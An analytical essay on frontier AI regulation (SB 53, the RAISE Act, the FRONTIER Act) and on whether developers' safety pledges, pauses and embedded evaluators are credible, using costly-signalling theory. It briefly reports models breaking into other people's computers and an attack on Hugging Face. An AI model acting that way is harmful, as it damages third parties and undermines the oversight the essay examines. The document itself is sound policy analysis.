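California's Senate Bill 53 applies to a developer once it has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company reviews catastrophic risks before releasing a model or using it extensively internally, and how it protects unreleased weights. These companies must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. These requirements cover much of the gap between training and release that had worried METR. But companies don't need the state's approval for a training run or have to tell the state that one has started, and they must assess risks before training only if they have committed to do so in their own frameworks.

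New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Amodei groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two laws as transparency legislation.

The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) says the Act's requirements increase with the size of the developer. Large developers would have to publish and follow safety frameworks, and private verification organisations would review their work. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers and write minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days, according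 to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds that determine who is covered. The sponsors' summary mentions no matching power to lower them as algorithms improve.

Review under the FRONTIER Act would probably come too late to stop a training run. IAPP's *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes the June draft that became the Act as relying entirely on private audits after training, with no federal veto and no licences for models. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the July bill but objected to waiting until "a catastrophe is imminent" and wanted the government to have more ways to act early (Fathom, 2026).

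The June package might also have prevented states from requiring review before training, which federal law did not require either. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that the package would override, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models, including what developers do before deployment. Amodei's November principles would avoid this, since he wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every safety rule.

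A much stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. It would also pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive regulation. It is the only one of these federal bills that would clearly stop training, and it would do so without reviewing each run.

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, thought the form of the Democrats' AI legislation was still unclear and that states might move faster.

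### Incumbents and an unchecked regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, called Amodei's November essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) summarises his argument that only established laboratories can afford large legal teams, so they will write the rules and use them to keep others out. He also complains that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

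The usual reply to the complaint about incumbents is that small companies would not have to comply. OpenAI made this argument in 2023, when it proposed exempting models below a high threshold from licences and audits. Amodei's principles also apply only to companies at or near the frontier. In June Anthropic proposed covering developers that use more than 10²⁵ FLOP for a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Even GPT-4 exceeded the compute threshold, which now excludes few serious competitors, so the exemption depends mostly on the financial thresholds. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford lawyers to help it comply.

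This answers the complaint for a typical start-up, but less well for a company trying to become a frontier developer. Such a company would become subject to the whole system at once, perhaps on its first large run, under standards that older companies had helped to write. On the other hand, the wait between generations should hurt the leader more than its pursuers, because the leader is most likely to have a model that advances the frontier.

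The October draft offers some evidence of what incumbents do when they write the rules. Anthropic proposed self-certified auditors and a very high bar for blocking a model, which would have placed little burden on a new competitor. Le Pogam fears rules so heavy that only the largest companies survive them. The draft suggests that companies may have more to gain from rules too light to inconvenience anyone, which is closer to what Westover and Sheffield fear.

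He complains about officials but overlooks Anthropic's June framework, which suggests several ways to restrain them. The agency might have to sue rather than impose penalties itself, with a fast procedure for emergencies. It could act only on the listed failings, not on its own opinion of the risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could appeal to a court. These precautions look sensible after the White House's interventions at CAISI in 2026.

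But Anthropic designed them for a power over deployment. The failing that concerns actual danger refers to models "as deployed", and a model that is about to be trained has not been deployed. Officials would have to rely on a forecast to block the run, and the developer could fairly say that they were acting on an opinion. A court would have little besides the forecast to go on. The earlier the authority can step in, the more discretion it needs, so the power Amodei asked for in November requires stronger checks on officials than the one he asked for in June. Limiting early intervention to things an inspector can verify, such as security and monitoring, would remove most of that discretion.

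## Whether the commitments are meant seriously

The developers' main commitments differ a good deal in what triggers them, who decides, what developers give up to keep them, who can check compliance and what happens after a breach.

| Commitment | Trigger | Who decides | Cost of keeping it | Who can check | If the company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on review before training, 2023 | "At some point" | OpenAI | Nothing until then | Nobody | Nothing |
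| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026 | A model nears a dangerous level before the safeguards are ready | Anthropic's staff | A halted training run | The board and the Trust | Bad publicity, unless Anthropic amends the policy first |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A risk threshold that each company defines | The company | A halted training run | Outsiders, if the company publishes enough | Bad publicity |
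| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | None needed | Each company, in talks with the evaluator | Staff time, possible leaks, awkward findings | The evaluators | They can say so, if their terms allow it |
| OpenAI's safety cases, 2026 | A frontier RL run is about to continue | Senior leaders, each with a veto | Delay and paperwork | A board committee and auditors | No stated penalty |
| White House Accord, 2026 | None, and no date for the first audit | Each company, which picks its auditor | Controls and audits | The auditor | Bad publicity |
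| Anthropic's 14-day wait, 2026 | A model that advances the frontier finishes training | Anthropic | Probably a few days of research | Perhaps METR's embedded team | Bad publicity |

Triggers have become much clearer since 2023. Someone with access to Anthropic's records could tell whether 14 days had passed, whereas nobody could have said when "some point" had arrived. Checking has improved too, mainly because METR now has desks at Anthropic. But each company still decides for itself whether it has to act, and usually risks only bad publicity if it doesn't.

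Observers can't tell whether a commitment is sincere from how precise it is. To learn about a company's intentions from a promise, they have to ask what kind of company would have been unwilling to make it.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it. The political science paper *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that people cannot credibly reveal what only they know when others can see that they have a reason to bluff. An AI developer has such a reason, since customers, recruits and regulators will treat it better if they think it is careful.

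Suppose there are two developers, one careful and one careless, and outsiders can't tell which is which. A reputation for care is worth $100 million to either. Promising to seek independent review at some point costs nothing, so both do it. An outsider who gave each developer an even chance of being the careful one has no reason to change that estimate after hearing the promises.

Now suppose that either company could delay its next model at a cost of $250 million. The careful company values the extra safety itself at $200 million and the reputation at another $100 million, so it delays. The careless company would gain only the reputation and lose $150 million, so it carries on. This time outsiders learn which company is which. Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* describes the same mechanism among states, where a signal that requires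 a large sacrifice is informative because those who care less won't send it.

A promise that is easy to make can also show that a company is serious, provided that breaking it brings a severe penalty. The penalty deters careless companies, which expect to break the promise, more than careful ones, which expect to keep it. If the penalty is a week of bad headlines, though, a careless company may well decide that it can tolerate them and make the promise anyway.

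If a share sale raised the value of a reputation for being careful to $600 million, the careless company would delay too. Even if investors still thought it was just as likely to be careless as careful, they would pay it half that amount, $300 million, which is more than the delay costs. A sacrifice that would be convincing in an ordinary year may therefore be weak evidence of care shortly before a company sells shares.

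*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing the thing it stands for. A published safety policy is quite easy to fake. Moving dozens of engineers from building models to securing them, as Anthropic did in 2026, is much harder, at least in front of an evaluator who can see what they are working on. The paper also notes that a signal's meaning may shift with incentives. Publishing a safety framework was unusual in September 2023, but a developer that publishes one in California today may simply be obeying the law.

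### "Decoding Intentions" and Altman's objection

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied these ideas to AI. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote the paper, and Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time.

CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. The paper lists four kinds, and later events offer an example of each:

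- Tying hands means making a commitment in front of an audience. Anthropic did this with its pledge to pause.
- Sunk costs come at the start. OpenAI's work to isolate its training environments is an example.
- Installment costs fall due later. OpenAI's monitoring of its agents uses extra compute for as long as the company keeps it running.
- Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender may recover some of them. A company that pays for research into how its models work internally may also use the results to fix its products.

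Tying hands with a public pledge is the most common kind of commitment in this debate and probably the weakest, because the company can usually withdraw the pledge. Anthropic's reputation did suffer when it withdrew its pledge in February 2026, but evidently not enough to deter investors, who put in $81 billion nine months later.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared two cases in which companies had gone beyond public statements. OpenAI published a system card describing GPT-4's risks, but in their view its release of ChatGPT undermined that message because it appeared to have spurred "frantic corner-cutting" elsewhere in the industry. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a product of similar ability. They treated the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up revenue it might have earned by going first.

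The delay is better evidence than the system card because it is harder to fake. But outsiders could not see how much revenue Anthropic had given up, or whether the company, then young, had other reasons to wait. The delay also shows only what Anthropic was willing to do when it was behind, and by 2026 it was one of the leaders.

*The Deferral Trap* describes a later parallel. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not intend to release to the public because of the model's hacking abilities. It instead gave access to selected technology partners so that they could strengthen their defences first. Anthropic had combined the two acts that the CSET paper contrasted. How much Anthropic gave up is again hard to judge, since a model considered too dangerous for general sale also attracts a lot of attention.

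Altman objected strongly to the CSET paper. According to Futurism, the New York Times saw an email in which he said he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as academic work.

In the published parts of the email, Altman complains about the damage the paper might do and does not say that it is wrong. A chief executive whose company is under investigation can reasonably prefer that directors criticise it in private. But the paper might do damage because outsiders give weight to a director's criticism. They do so because she knows the company well and has something to lose by speaking, which are also good reasons to take the paper seriously.

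Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reports that, according to Toner, Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board while they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. They fired him that November, but he returned after staff threatened to leave, and Toner resigned. Toner is a party to the dispute, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. If her account is accurate, it is evidence about how Altman treated an overseer who criticised him, but much weaker evidence about whether he believed what he had written in February 2023.

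### Belief, obligation and conduct

People who ask whether a commitment was serious may be asking whether the speaker believed it, whether it bound the company, or whether the company acted on it. These questions need different evidence and can have different answers.

The best evidence of what someone believes is what they said or did when they had little to gain from it. Amodei writes that he was working on AI's risks as early as 2016, long before he founded Anthropic, when the subject could not have helped anyone sell a chatbot. Private messages would also help, but outsiders rarely see them except through leaks and lawsuits.

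The text of a commitment and the law show whether a lab is obliged to keep it. OpenAI's sentence about review before training did not commit the company to anything, however strongly Altman believed it. California can hold a developer to its safety framework even if the developer's executives consider the process a nuisance.

Records of what companies did include compliance scores, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, and METR's count of safety policies. Sixteen companies promised at Seoul to publish a safety policy and four more joined them, but METR had found only twelve published policies by December 2025, so at least eight signatories had apparently not kept the promise. A good record doesn't prove that a company believes in its commitments, because it may comply out of fear of its customers or a regulator.

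Anthropic's known pauses came after it had withdrawn the pledge. A reader would therefore conclude from its written obligations alone that it became less careful in 2026, but from its pauses alone that it became more careful.

For the same reason, a reversal does not prove that the original promise was insincere. Suppose a company values the safety gained from a delay at $200 million, expects the delay to cost $150 million, and promises to delay if necessary. Two years later its products earn far more, so the same delay would cost $1 billion. The company breaks its promise, although it did not lie and cares about safety as much as before.

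Companies may become less willing to keep a commitment as their business incentives change, and a more capable model can make a delay more expensive. In comments on a draft report for California, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) called purely voluntary transparency commitments "inherently unstable".

A company that never meant to keep its promise would probably have dropped it at about the same time as a sincere one, so the reversal alone doesn't show which kind of company made it. To show insincerity, a critic would need evidence from when the company made or repeated the promise, such as an internal plan that assumed it would never pause. No such plan has come to light at Anthropic. But even a sincere company could have foreseen that stopping would come to mean giving up more, and Anthropic should have warned people how much the pledge depended on that.

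### Leaders waiting for the right moment

The most generous reading is that the leaders believe what they say and have been waiting to exercise caution until it would do the most good. This requires that the dangers are real, that restraint does more good with stronger models, and that the leaders can recognise when that point has arrived.

The best evidence that the commitments are meant seriously is that both companies slowed some of their work in 2026, after their models had started breaking into other people's computers. Amodei had also explained why he thought a pause in 2023 would have wasted time, and his explanation is at least consistent with what he did later.

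Some of his opponents accept that he is sincere. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* is by a critic who thinks people trust the company too much. After years of arguing with its employees, the critic concluded that its leaders were "at least reasonably earnestly trying to do good things within their worldview", and so argues against the worldview, including the belief that controlling a superintelligence is probably not that hard. This concession is more useful than a friend's praise, but sincerity is not enough, because a sincere person who underestimates the problem will slow down too late.

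Alexander's comparison with ExxonMobil raises the obvious objection that the people who decide when to stop are the ones who profit from carrying on. Amodei writes that if he came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop", but he does not say what evidence would change his mind. thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei would realise he was wrong and then stop. Anthropic's 2023 policy partly answered this by setting a test and a warning level in advance, so that nobody would have to recognise the danger in the middle of a race.

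OpenAI's record is another reason for doubt. Despite its employees' earlier warnings, the company paused only after the attack on Hugging Face. If that was the right time to pause, OpenAI learned this from an accident that happened to do little damage. The leaders may be sincere about waiting and still be poor judges of how long to wait.

### Leaders who cannot act alone

Another explanation is that the leaders want everyone to slow down, but a company that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* took this position in June 2026. As Dawn quotes it, one laboratory could pause immediately, but this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause because it would only change who was in front. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories to take part, rules for starting and ending it, and somebody to oversee it. In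 *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also wanted to combine voluntary action by companies with government action that binds everyone.

His requests for an antitrust waiver and federal legislation fit this explanation well. So does Altman's reply to the September essay, since he supported pacing without promising that OpenAI would go first.

Amodei thinks one company can achieve something alone by setting an example in what he calls the Race to the Top. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to coordinate it and people tend to underestimate it. He does not use the phrase to mean that careful people should rush to build safe AI before careless people build the unsafe kind. He also claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or a substantial part of its lead, for the sake of its mission.

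He admits that the theory contains "a real tension". A leading company has more influence over the others, but by staying ahead it also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote he adds that a company in second place can still have some of this influence. thezvi points out that this weakens his case, because if Anthropic could set an example from second place, it needs another reason to stay in first.

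thezvi has a smaller worry about Amodei's habit of asking recruits to tell rivals why they chose Anthropic. Candidates who want a job there have a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not they care about them. To some extent, then, rivals may be responding to cheap talk from job applicants.

OpenAI copied the pledge on evaluators within a day, yet Anthropic expects nobody to copy a pause, probably because a pause would cost a rival sales. A rival that promises to admit evaluators looks good to recruits and can still sell its next model on time, but one that copies a pause loses sales to any company that doesn't. The Race to the Top should therefore work best for practices that cost companies few sales and worst for restraint that costs them many. This also helps explain why OpenAI matched the promise of employee-like access so quickly but offered narrower terms when it had to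 provide it.

This explanation does not fit well with Amodei's opposition to a pause. If competition were the only obstacle, he should welcome a pause that bound everyone, but he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. A pause that included China would address the first reason but not the other two. thezvi wants him to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it, and suspects his answer would be no.

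Critics who find pacing too weak mostly disagree with Amodei about that answer. Congressman Ro Khanna said that Amodei's September plan "doesn't go nearly far enough", according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). He wanted a ban on AI that improves itself, and criminal penalties for developers whose AI does illegal things. Congressman Ted Lieu welcomed the evaluators but thought they would have limited effect if Anthropic couldn't control its models. He asked Amodei to certify that he could turn the models off. Common Dreams quotes Senator Bernie Sanders as saying that people racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes rather than ease up on the gas.

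None of this shows that Amodei is pretending. Whether someone asks for more time or a ban depends on whether they think careful companies can make AI safe. But his support for joint restraint is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks. In his September essay he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A lab leader with no interest in safety could support a slowdown that protected their company's lead.

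A company that cannot act alone can still say exactly what it would do if others joined in. Anthropic said little about this in June 2026. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* said the company gave few specifics and had loosely modeled its idea on the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles. The five principles of November are a considerable improvement. An offer to stop for a stated period if named rivals did the same would be better still, because Anthropic would lose nothing if they refused, and if they accepted it could no longer use their inaction as an excuse.

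### Reputation, recruitment and a share sale

The cynical reading is that leaders talk about restraint because it helps their companies. Big customers want a supplier that seems safe, talented people want to feel good about where they work, and investors like to hear that a product is powerful. On this reading, executives would make such statements whether or not they were true, because they are easy to make.

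Critics can point to the timing of Anthropic's June 2026 call for a way to pause AI. The company had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. It had also filed confidentially for a stock market flotation days before the call, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

Others point to marketing and recruitment. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, says Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself when it amended its pause pledge. She thinks the company had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from present products, such as the use of Claude in fraud. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Samin argues that Anthropic attracts idealistic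 staff by talking about safety in public, much as OpenAI once attracted them with its nonprofit structure. He accuses the company of lobbying against making policies like its own mandatory.

Amodei hardly disputes that safety helps with hiring, since his "Race to the Top" argument depends on it. He and his critics disagree about whether the company adopted the practice for that reason.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI bases his judgment on lobbying. He called Amodei's November essay very good, but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was the October draft, which contained almost none of what the essay proposed. He does not believe the draft was a mistake, and thinks Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions".

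This lobbying is the best evidence for the cynical reading, because a company has less need to impress the public in private. Bullock also proposed a fair test, in which somebody writes the strong bill that Amodei describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports the bill. Amodei has promised to make advocating for his principles "one of my top priorities". Bullock predicted that the company would keep opposing strong legislation, but said he would love to be wrong.

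The argument from timing is weaker. A company growing this fast is nearly always about to raise money or has just done so, so almost any statement it makes will look suspiciously well timed. And even if a company benefits from a statement, that doesn't prove it made the statement for that reason. Alberto Romero points out that a chief executive who has to satisfy investors can care about other things too.

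The cynical reading also does not easily explain the expensive decisions. Anthropic announced the delay to its next model eleven days after its shares began trading, too late to raise the price at which it had sold them. Executives may still have hoped to please shareholders or regulators. But a company interested only in its image could have published the essay and started training in November as planned.

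### Motive or accountability

Dave Karpf, who often dissects essays by technology executives, thinks it is a mistake to rely on anyone's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei has a conscience and is sincere, but thinks nobody can read the September essay neutrally. Readers who already trust Amodei will find it responsible, and those who already think he is a huckster will find more of the same.

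Karpf argues that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the share sale. He adds that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic and that the company can revise any part that gets in its way. He doesn't want the pace of AI to depend on good intentions, because he thinks they shift in predictable ways when enough money is involved.

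Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former OpenAI director, had reached a similar conclusion in 2024. Hetzner quotes their article in the Economist, which argued that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI. From their experience on its board, they believed that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but he returned within days. A promise that relies on a company's internal checks depends on the people who would have to enforce it against their own colleagues.

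Karpf applies this to the embedded evaluators, who lack the legal backing of bank supervisors. He also asks who will pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the lab employees beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the lab, and if they earn as much, the money will probably come from the same funders. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

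The comparison to Andersen is too harsh on METR, which can afford to pay its own staff. It fits Accenture better, because Andersen sold Enron consulting as well as audits. Karpf's point about salaries applies to both METR and Accenture. A law wouldn't entirely solve that problem, since bank supervisors also leave to work for banks, but banks are legally required to admit their replacements.

Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had already asked for a law on evaluators in September, and in November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as quoted by thezvi. The two men agree on that point, but Karpf can still object to a company helping to write the rules that will govern it, which carries an obvious risk of regulatory capture.

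If outsiders can enforce a commitment, they have much less need to know whether the speaker meant it. This is the main attraction of Karpf's approach, because outsiders are bad at judging sincerity and somewhat better at checking contracts and logs. But they can enforce only what they can define and check, and thezvi thinks even mandatory risk reports are useful only to the extent that companies respect the spirit of the exercise.

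The exemption for safety research in Anthropic's 14-day wait shows why motive still matters. A manager who believes in the rule will not claim the exemption for doubtful projects, but another could describe the same projects as safety work without breaking the rule as written. Someone who has only the published policy could not tell the two managers apart.
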